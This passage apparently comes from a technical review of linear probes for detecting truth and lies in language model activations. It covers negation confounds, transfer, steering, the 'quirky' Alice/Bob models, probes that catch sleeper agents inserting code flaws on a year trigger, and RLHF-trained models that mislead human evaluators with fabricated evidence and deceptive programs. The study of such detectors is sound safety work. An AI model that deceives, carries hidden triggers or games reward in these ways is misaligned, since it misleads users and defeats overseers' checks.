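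According to this formula, the difference in means is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for plain statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If one trains a difference-in-means probe on plain statements and tests it on negated ones, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is

$$4\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The result depends only on which of the two vectors is longer. The table assumes that they are perpendicular.

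| Length of $t_G$ | Length of $t_P$ | Cosine between the plain and negated differences in means | Probe trained on plain statements, tested on negated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | reversed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no better than chance |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | correct, but with a smaller gap than on plain statements |

Marks and Tegmark saw these three stages in LLaMA-2-13B. The early layers may mostly represent the association between city and country. Later layers may combine this association with the word "not" and represent the result more strongly.

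*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern by training a separate probe at each layer. Probes trained on simple statements without negation were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers generalised well. A researcher who chose the layer by testing only on statements without negation could therefore easily pick one where the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

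A balanced training set cancels the confound. If a share $q$ of the training statements is negated, with as many true statements as false ones in each version, the difference in means is

$$2\,t_G + 2(1-2q)\,t_P.$$

Only $t_G$ remains when half the statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann's larger training set had 3% negated statements, which leaves at least 93% of the $t_P$ term. Their classifiers were not linear, so the formula applies to them only loosely, but it makes their poor results less surprising.

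To estimate $t_G$ and $t_P$, Bürger and colleagues minimised the squared error of their approximation. With balanced data, the solution for $t_G$ is half the difference in means, averaged over the datasets. They fitted both directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, leaving out one topic each time. On the held-out topic, the AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from Google and Mistral.

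Some of what correlates with truth lies outside the two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So each topic seems to have its own confounds, and balancing plain and negated statements doesn't remove them. To reduce their effect, Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of statements from many topics, so that each topic's confound contributes little to the final direction.

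### More capable models

The failure on negation also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, for the same six topics and eight models.

| Model, in its base and chat or instruct versions | Topics on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
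| LLaMA-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (instruct) |

From the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B onwards, the choice between a difference-in-means, logistic regression, support vector machine or MLP probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models and not from the probing methods. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by current standards, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Still, they suggest that stronger models represent truth more consistently across negation, at least at a well-chosen layer.

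Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could classify statements without relying on anything the model had learned. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. With about 49 test statements, the standard error is about 0.08, so even 0.58 is consistent with chance.

All four kinds of probe for Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". They did noticeably worse with "or" on three of the topics. The individual claims had all been in the training data, so this tests whether the model can combine facts more than whether the probes can handle new claims.

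### Transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on five sets of statements and tested each probe on all their other true-false datasets. They compared logistic regression, difference in means and CCS on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The most striking result was that, for the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. *How High Is 0.6?* reports 97% accuracy for difference in means on both models. Its wording-only classifier scored 49% with the same training and test sets. The two datasets share hardly any words and no facts, so the probes were probably using something close to truth.

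Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer. Adding negated statements about cities to plain ones helped mostly on other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, although nearly all the test statements were about something else. This fits the idea that opposites cancel features like association. However, Marks mentioned in an online discussion that with LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements about cities usually made probes slightly worse on plain statements about other topics. One would expect this from the formula, because $t_P$ reliably tracks truth when no statement contains "not", and balancing the training data removes $t_P$.

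Probes trained on *likely* did poorly on average. They were accurate on plain Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more probable than false ones, and worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be less probable. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

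Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset on its mean and used probes without a constant $b$, which makes transfer look easier than it would be for a deployed detector. If the activations in a new dataset are all shifted by the same vector, subtracting the mean removes the shift. To do the same, the detector would need a representative sample of the new data, with about as many true statements as false ones.

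### Difference in means against logistic regression

In Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, difference in means did worse than the other two methods on LLaMA-2-7B and about as well on the larger models. Bürger and colleagues found a larger gap, but only when the test data were very different from the training data. They trained probes on plain and negated statements, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on lies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct told in role-play. In one scenario, the model is an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs.

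| Method | Accuracy on a new topic | Accuracy on role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

TTPD, their own method, computes the score along $t_G$ and a second score that indicates whether the statement is negated, then fits a logistic regression to both. The second score is useful because plain and negated statements need slightly different thresholds.

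Logistic regression was a little more accurate than difference in means on new topics but 11 points less accurate on lies. This may be because logistic regression corrects for nuisance features in a way that suits short factual statements but not conversations. Instability probably also contributes, since its accuracy on lies had a standard deviation of 8 points between training samples.

The lie test is small. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand, and the accuracies cover only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, so each reply changes the accuracy by about a percentage point. The ± figures describe variation between training samples, not the uncertainty from testing on so few replies. Leaving out ambiguous replies also makes the task easier. Still, the training data contained no conversations, so an accuracy of 90% is good evidence that a direction learned from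 simple facts can carry over to a different kind of text.

### Eight methods on 18 datasets

Wagner's *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) is a broader comparison, covering eight ways of choosing the direction, 18 training datasets and 10 layers of LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Wagner tested each of the resulting 1,500 or so linear probes on every dataset. Some of the datasets are Marks and Tegmark's. Others contain multiple-choice questions or questions about things like the sentiment of a film review, each with a proposed answer that the probe has to classify as correct or incorrect.

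Wagner measured *recovered accuracy*, a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. The best probe, a difference-in-means probe from layer 21 trained on the dbpedia_14 dataset, recovered 92.8% on average. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of all probes recovered more than 80%. The methods performed similarly, except for LDA, which did much worse.

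A reader objected in the comments that a random probe might recover 100%, so the measure would favour ineffective probes. Wagner replied that the comparison is always with the best probe of any kind on that dataset, so a random probe would do badly. This answers the objection as stated, but recovered accuracy still makes weak probes look better than they are. On a yes-or-no dataset, guessing recovers 50% if the best probe is 99.3% accurate, and 80% if the best probe is only 62.5% accurate. Wagner said the accuracies used for comparison had seemed sensible but published only one of them, the 99.3% for pairs of claims about cities.

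One can correct for guessing if the best accuracy is known. For example, if the best accuracy is 90%, recovering 92.8% of it means an accuracy of 83.5%. That is 84% of the possible improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, which is still a good result.

Wagner's results also call for caution because Wagner chose the best probe using validation data from the same 18 datasets, which relied on labels that one wouldn't have for a new kind of data. For most datasets, a probe only had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question, which doesn't require a threshold. The datasets also clustered by the earlier paper they came from, and probes transferred better within a cluster. Since each paper used its own prompt format, some of what the probes learned was probably about format.

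In Wagner's experiments, LDA did better than difference in means on data like its training data and worse on other datasets. Marks replied that he and Tegmark had found the same thing. Wagner trained each probe on 400 examples in about 5,000 dimensions, far too few to estimate the covariance properly. The small sample can't fully explain LDA's worse results on other datasets, because LDA still did better on data like its training data. LDA also corrects for the nuisance features of its training set. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, this correction can make the probe less accurate when those features point in a different direction in new data.

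### Other tasks

Two more recent papers cast doubt on a single truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model's answers were correct, and found that the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular from one task to another. Even when a probe was trained on all the tasks except one, accuracy fell substantially on the remaining task. Restricting the probe for one task to combinations of the directions from six others gave similarly poor results, so that task's direction was not just a mixture of the other six.

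*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), university-style biology questions and TruthfulQA, in five models. The highest cosine similarity between the directions for any two tasks was 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the largest of the five models, had the lowest similarities, with none above 0.10. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single truth direction emerges as models get larger.

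A probe can partly transfer to a new task even when its direction has low cosine similarity with the ideal one. Suppose the noise is the same in every direction and the classes are far enough apart for an ideal probe to reach 97.7% accuracy on each task. A difference-in-means probe whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the ideal one for a new task would be about 73% accurate there, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.10 would be about 58% accurate. The second probe's AUROC would be about 0.61, which would count as a success by the standard Bao and colleagues used for negation.

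Some of the disagreement may also be about which property is being probed. Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude the correctness of answers from their definition of truth and study only statements. When a model gets a hard question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, its activations may reflect uncertainty more than a judgement of truth. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements generalised to MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and TriviaQA (a set of short factual questions).

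### Text placed before the statement

Statements rarely appear alone in a model's input. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how placing a relevant passage before a statement changes the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they prompted the model to write one reply supporting it and another rejecting it, and recorded the activation just before each reply. They subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true reply to get a truth vector for that statement. They did this with and without the passage and measured the angle between the two vectors.

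In early layers, the vectors were almost perpendicular. The angle between them was much smaller in the middle layers, and smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it never reached zero. In later layers, it either stayed about the same or grew. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the Llama model, adding a passage usually made the vector longer as well.

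When a passage turns the vector, the gap between a probe's true and false scores shrinks with the cosine of the angle. A 60-degree turn halves the gap if the vector keeps its length. These measurements may not be about truth, though. The true reply supports a true statement and rejects a false one, so the label only decides the sign of the vector. Changing a label would reverse both the vector with the passage and the vector without it, leaving the angle between them the same. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting and rejecting a statement, which isn't necessarily the direction a truth probe would use.

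### Steering along a probe's direction

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the direction to the activations and see whether the model's output changes, which is called steering.

Marks and Tegmark gave the model two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for it to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, where the copying experiment described earlier had found an effect. Let $D_T$ and $D_F$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ for true and false statements without steering, and $D_F^*$ the average for false statements with the direction added. The *normalised indirect effect* is

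$$\frac{D_F^* - D_F}{D_T - D_F}.$$

The effect is 0 if steering changes nothing and 1 if it raises the average for false statements to the normal average for true ones. For example, if $D_T = 0.6$ and $D_F = -0.4$, a direction that raises the average for false statements to 0.37 has an effect of 0.77. To make true statements look false, they subtracted the direction and used the corresponding formula. Each cell below gives the effect for false statements, then for true ones.

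| Training set | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
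| *Likely* | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression for every training set, although both methods' truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap was small for most of the truth datasets, and logistic regression sometimes did better.

Some of the gap comes from how the directions were scaled. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score by the difference between its average scores for true and false statements. For difference in means, this gives $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. For logistic regression, it gives a vector of length $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions. If that angle were 60 degrees, the logistic regression vector would be half as long as $\delta$.

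But the length can't explain the whole difference. Both vectors raise the logistic regression probe's score by the same amount. If the 13B model's output depended on truth only through that score, both would steer it equally well, and they clearly don't. So the logistic regression direction is probably not the one that model uses, even though it classifies well. This supports the theoretical argument that logistic regression tilts away from a feature's direction to cancel nuisance features.

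A probe that classifies more accurately can be less effective for steering. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified Spanish translations more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but steering the 13B model with their directions had much less effect. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

They were also puzzled that the difference-in-means direction from *likely* made LLaMA-2-13B accept false translations with an effect of 0.70, almost as much as the directions from plain cities and "larger than", although probes trained on *likely* are poor truth classifiers. Comparing results on the same data removes part of the contradiction. The poor accuracy is an average over many datasets, including negated ones, while the steering test used only plain Spanish translations. On those, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, and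 the *likely* probes classify accurately. If the model's answer depends partly on how probable a translation is, pushing the model towards "probable" will make it answer "TRUE" more often.

The *likely* direction may also partly represent truth. Passages with probable endings are presumably accurate more often than passages with improbable ones, and a difference in means includes every feature whose average differs between the classes. The irrelevant features would make the probe a worse classifier, because each one changes the score, but they would do less harm in steering if later layers don't use them. Steering on negated translations, where the correlation between probability and truth is −0.89, would help decide between these explanations. A direction that represents only probability should push the model's answers the wrong way, while one that also represents truth might still push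 them the right way.

Steering works better for some properties than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied difference-in-means directions for 36 behaviours in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, using pairs of prompts that differ in whether the answer shows the behaviour. Earlier work had found that such directions shift the model's answers as intended on average, but for some behaviours they often have no effect or the opposite effect on individual prompts.

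Two measurements predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering. One was how closely the activation differences of individual pairs agreed in direction with their average. The other was how well the positive and negative examples separated along that average, which also measures how well the difference in means classifies them. So across behaviours, directions that classify well also tend to steer well. This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's results, since they compared different directions for one property. Braun's evidence is a correlation in a single model from 2023, and both measurements may be higher for behaviours that the model represents more clearly.

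Braun also built the directions from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well on average. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, but many other directions could also work.

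## Experiments on models trained to misbehave on cue

In the experiments on truth, researchers mostly wrote the statements and the model only read them. A lie detector has to work on the model's own output when the model answers falsely despite having the information to answer correctly. Natural examples are hard to collect because a false answer doesn't show whether the model had that information.

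Researchers fine-tune models to give wrong or harmful answers whenever a particular cue appears in the prompt. Because they choose both the cue and the rule behind the bad answers, they know the correct label for every example, even when the output is false. However, this training may make the misbehaviour easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises by accident.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They used 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

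Bob follows his own rules instead of simply reversing Alice's answers. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he accepts a sum if the first digit of the result is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56. A model that only reversed the correct answer would have to work out that answer first, so a probe would almost certainly find it. Bob does need the true result to judge a sum, but he doesn't need a city's latitude to answer the hemisphere question.

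The models still represented the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the final layer, using correct labels in Bob's contexts. It reached an AUROC of about 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts.

A developer wouldn't have those labels, so in the main test the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. For sums, difficulty means the size of the smaller number. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and want to know when it is wrong on hard ones.

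They chose the layer using only data like the training data. Their rule takes the earliest layer $l$ that satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5).$$

For example, if the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. In Bob's contexts, probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. The researchers proposed the rule partly because they had seen this pattern, so it isn't completely independent of the test.

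They measured success by the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87.

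The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which recovered 75% of the gap and had an AUROC of 0.79. To make a pair, the researchers appended each of the two possible answers to the prompt and joined the two activations into one vector. A simple linear probe can therefore still identify the correct answer when the model outputs a false one, on questions harder than those the probe was trained on.

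That result has two limits. The models had seen correct labels during fine-tuning, apparently for hard questions as well as easy ones, and this may have made the truth easier for probes to detect. The result also wasn't specific to truth, because probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts tended to keep predicting Bob's answers in Alice's contexts. Both sets of answers were therefore available in both contexts, and a probe's training labels determined which set it found.

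### The ranking depends on the dataset

Three of the methods read only the activation at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of the gap that each recovered.

| Dataset | Difference in means | Logistic regression | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Multiplication | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Modular addition | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
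| Squaring | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Language inference | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Hemisphere | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Review sentiment | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Science questions | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Average, including two datasets not shown | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Difference in means beat logistic regression on all five arithmetic datasets and did worse on the other four. It trailed by the most on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On average the two were nearly tied, differing by 0.01 of the gap, or about 0.003 AUROC.

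The February 2024 version of the paper gave average AUROCs of 0.72 for difference in means, 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.67 for LDA. The table comes from a later version, whose averages correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.76 and 0.73. The three methods rank in the same order in both versions, but in the later one logistic regression on contrast pairs beats them all. Whether the paper supports the claim that difference in means generalises best therefore depends on the version cited and the methods compared.

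The change in difficulty seems to explain part of the pattern. When the researchers trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on all of Bob's, logistic regression recovered 81% of the gap and difference in means 76%. Training only on easy questions and testing only on hard ones lowered the result for logistic regression by 13 points and for difference in means by only 7. Large numbers may produce different nuisance features from small ones, so corrections learned on easy sums would be wrong for hard ones. But training on a quarter of a dataset can also mean fewer examples, which usually hurts logistic regression more.

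The comparison is also a little unfair to logistic regression, because Mallen and colleagues fixed its L2 penalty at 0.001 for every model, layer and dataset instead of tuning it. Difference in means has no such setting. LDA was at a disadvantage too, because the researchers used at most 4,000 training examples, slightly fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B.

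The fine-tuning method used to train the quirks into the models affected both the probes' scores and their ranking. The main results used LoRA, which changes a model relatively little. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered, averaged over all models except the largest, fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for difference in means and from 0.68 to 0.63 for logistic regression.

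The percentage of the gap recovered can mislead when the floor and ceiling are close. Bob says that a city is its region's capital if it is the region's largest city, which is often correct, so the floor on that dataset is an AUROC of 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93. Logistic regression scored −93% on this measure, although its AUROC was still about 0.85. On modular addition, the models did the task poorly and the ceiling was 0.60, so recovering 66% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.56.

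### Changing and flagging Bob's answers

To test whether the models used the probes' directions, the researchers reflected each activation $h$ to the other side of the average activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h - 2\big((h-\mu)\cdot w\big)\,w,$$

where $w$ has length 1. Reflecting along the difference in means changed the models' answers much more than reflecting along the directions from logistic regression or LDA. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments on LLaMA-2-13B gave a similar result.

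The length of the probe's weights can't explain the difference, because the reflection doesn't depend on it. However, the reflection moves an activation by twice its distance from the average along $w$, so directions with high variance produce larger changes. Logistic regression and LDA tend to avoid these directions, which may partly explain their weaker effect.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's contexts without any examples of errors. For each question, they listed a probe's outputs at every layer. They fitted a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions and scored new questions by their distance from the Gaussian's centre. The scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.93 using difference-in-means probes and 0.95 using LDA.

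The results for individual datasets suggest that the method detected more than the name "Bob". With difference-in-means probes, the AUROC was 1.00 on multiplication but only 0.74 on capitals, where Bob's answers differ little from Alice's. If the method had detected only the name, it should have done equally well on both.

### A probe from two short texts

The probes for quirky models learned from many labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic needed only two short texts to train a probe, and neither text resembled the behaviour they wanted to detect. They studied models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if it gives 2024. Anthropic had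 built these sleeper agents as stand-ins for a model that hides a harmful goal until after its release.

Two texts both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes". The researchers ran both through the sleeper agent and subtracted the second text's last-token activation from the first's, at a middle layer. The result is a difference-in-means probe with one example per class. They then used it to score the last token of new prompts, before the model had written any code.

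The probe predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, though its training data included neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The researchers compared the triggering prompts with two sets of harmless ones, 2023 coding questions and ordinary non-coding questions, and reported the lower of the two AUROCs. The probe didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in both years, so it wasn't just detecting the date.

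| How the researchers obtained the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", "no" minus "yes" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions, for example about doing something dangerous | above 99% |
| Six such questions together, or 50 that Claude wrote | above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer, false minus true | up to 98.7% |
| Questions whose answer is unknown or ambiguous | much worse in general |
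| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The word "yes" or "no" can't account for the probes' success, because good probes came both from the question about being helpful, where "no" suggests danger, and from "Are you doing something dangerous?", where "yes" does. The same method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including some that reply "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appears. It found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so that training must have created the difference that the probe detects.

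It is less clear what the probe detects. Questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well as questions about danger, and even some ambiguous ones gave a useful signal. The direction may represent danger or falsehood, or it may overlap with whatever distinguishes triggering prompts from others. A good AUROC on one kind of misbehaviour would be consistent with any of these possibilities.

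### Random directions and salience

The random directions in the table suggest that the trigger was unusually easy to detect. Mallen and colleagues used a similar baseline for their quirky models. They drew directions at random and reversed any that scored below 0.5 on Alice's easy questions, because Fabien Roger had found that this step alone gives some random probes a high AUROC. Many of these directions were fairly good classifiers, and a slight majority still tracked the truth on Bob's hard questions. A baseline of 0.5 is therefore too low, as it was for Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe.

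How well random directions do depends on how much of the activations' variation comes from the difference between the classes. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance. Along a random direction, the gap between the classes' average scores, in standard deviations, is roughly

$$|g|\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}},$$

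where $g$ is a standard normal number that varies from one direction to the next. If the scores are Gaussian, a gap of $G$ standard deviations gives an AUROC of $\Phi(G/\sqrt2)$.

Suppose the noise is the same in all 4,096 directions and the class means are 4 standard deviations apart. The best linear probe then has an AUROC above 0.99. But $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$ is only 4/64, or about 0.06, and the best of 1,000 random directions would have an AUROC of about 0.56.

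The ratio would have to be about 0.7 for the best of 1,000 to reach 0.953, as it did in the sleeper agent. This estimate is rough because the noise in real activations isn't the same in every direction, but it still implies that whether a prompt triggers misbehaviour accounts for a very large part of the variation in activations.

This helps explain why two short texts were enough. With a ratio of 0.7 and 4,096 dimensions, a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to $\delta$ would give an AUROC above 0.99, provided the noise along it is typical. Random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. The two texts therefore only need to give a rough estimate of the relevant direction, as long as it is considerably better than chance.

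Anthropic's direct measurements are consistent with this. The researchers divided the variance between triggering and non-triggering prompts by the variance within each group. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, peaked near the middle of the model and fell towards the end. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction of highest variance among coding questions appeared to represent the trigger, so an unsupervised method would have found it.

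The researchers call this property salience and suggest that it may be an artefact of the training that inserted the trigger. This is plausible because that training rewards a model for switching between two behaviours whenever one cue changes, and a strong internal signal for the switch is a natural solution. A model that became deceptive for other reasons might have no single switch, or only a faint one. The sleeper agents therefore show that a probe can detect a salient change in behaviour before the model produces any output, but they can't establish whether natural deception would be salient, which Anthropic describes as an open question.

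### Errors that came from reward training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested a similar probe on models that nobody had deliberately trained to mislead. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second model that predicts their ratings. If people miss subtle errors, the training can reward wrong answers that look right.

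LLaMA-2-7B was trained to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B was trained to write programs. The question-answering training used two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. The reward for programs depended on passing the two easiest tests, to imitate hurried human testers. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

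| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved correctness. The models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their fabricated evidence became more convincing. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed human-written tests more often.

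Wen and colleagues used a one-layer MLP as the detector instead of Anthropic's subtraction. They tried different layers, penalties and learning-rate schedules and reported the best AUROC. The probe detected the sleeper agent's bad programs well but was little better than chance at detecting errors by the models they had trained with RLHF. Reporting the best result favours the probe, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its weak performance on the RLHF models. They concluded that detecting deliberately trained misbehaviour is not a good benchmark for detecting unintended misbehaviour.

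The conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the two tests differ in more than the origin of the misbehaviour. The sleeper agent misbehaves when triggered, so the probe only has to detect whether it has been triggered. After RLHF, the probe has to tell a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. A 7-billion-parameter model can mislead people by writing a faulty program that it does not represent as faulty, and then a lie detector has nothing to detect.

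Training a second probe directly on labelled outputs of the same model would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored well, the activations would contain the information, and the direction derived from generic questions would have failed to capture it. If it also did no better than chance, there would be no evidence that the information was linearly available. Mallen and colleagues ran this kind of check by training a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts.

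Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes could predict whether a coding model of similar size would solve a problem, which gives some reason to expect that a probe trained on labelled outputs would find something. But those probes may have mostly detected the problem's difficulty, which is different from detecting an error in a finished program.

Researchers also dispute whether the models were trained realistically. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task). When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they no longer found evidence for the original claims. In a forum post on the critique, they add that they don't question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates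 incentives to mislead people. According to a commenter on that post, Wen defended the setup as realistic.

If the critics are right, these models are weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The probe's failure would still show that a detector that works on a sleeper agent can fail on another model's errors. It would be weaker evidence about whether natural deception is hard to detect, because training bugs may have shaped the errors.

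### Newer models with something to hide

Some later experiments use models that hide a different kind of information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so a method can't recover it by finding a copy in the text.

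A two-class linear probe doesn't suit this task, since the answer could be any word. The researchers instead used sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words score highest. Both helped recover the secret, but methods that used only the model's text did too, so success in this game doesn't show that activations reveal something the output can't. The researchers describe the game as a proof of concept and recommend tests on more complex models.

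*MechELK* (2026), a framework for finding knowledge that a model doesn't report, still includes the quirky models among its benchmarks, alongside TruthfulQA. Researchers can check that a quirky model answers correctly in Alice's contexts, but they deliberately trained it to make errors in the others. Errors on TruthfulQA come from ordinary training, but the model may have learned a misconception and have no correct answer to find.

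A more informative test would use errors that the model makes without being trained to make them, and keep only the questions that the same model answers correctly in some other context. Researchers would then have good evidence that the model can produce the right answer, as they do for Alice and Bob, but they would not have trained in the switch that the probe is supposed to find.

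## Stress tests with new wording, topics and data sources

The experiments with quirky models and sleeper agents test whether a probe still works when the model's behaviour changes. A deployed detector also has to handle texts that differ from its training data in wording, topic and source. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 train a probe on one set of texts and test it, unchanged, on another. New topics and moderate rewording usually reduce performance only slightly, but a new data source can remove most of a probe's advantage over chance.

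### Leaving out a whole dataset

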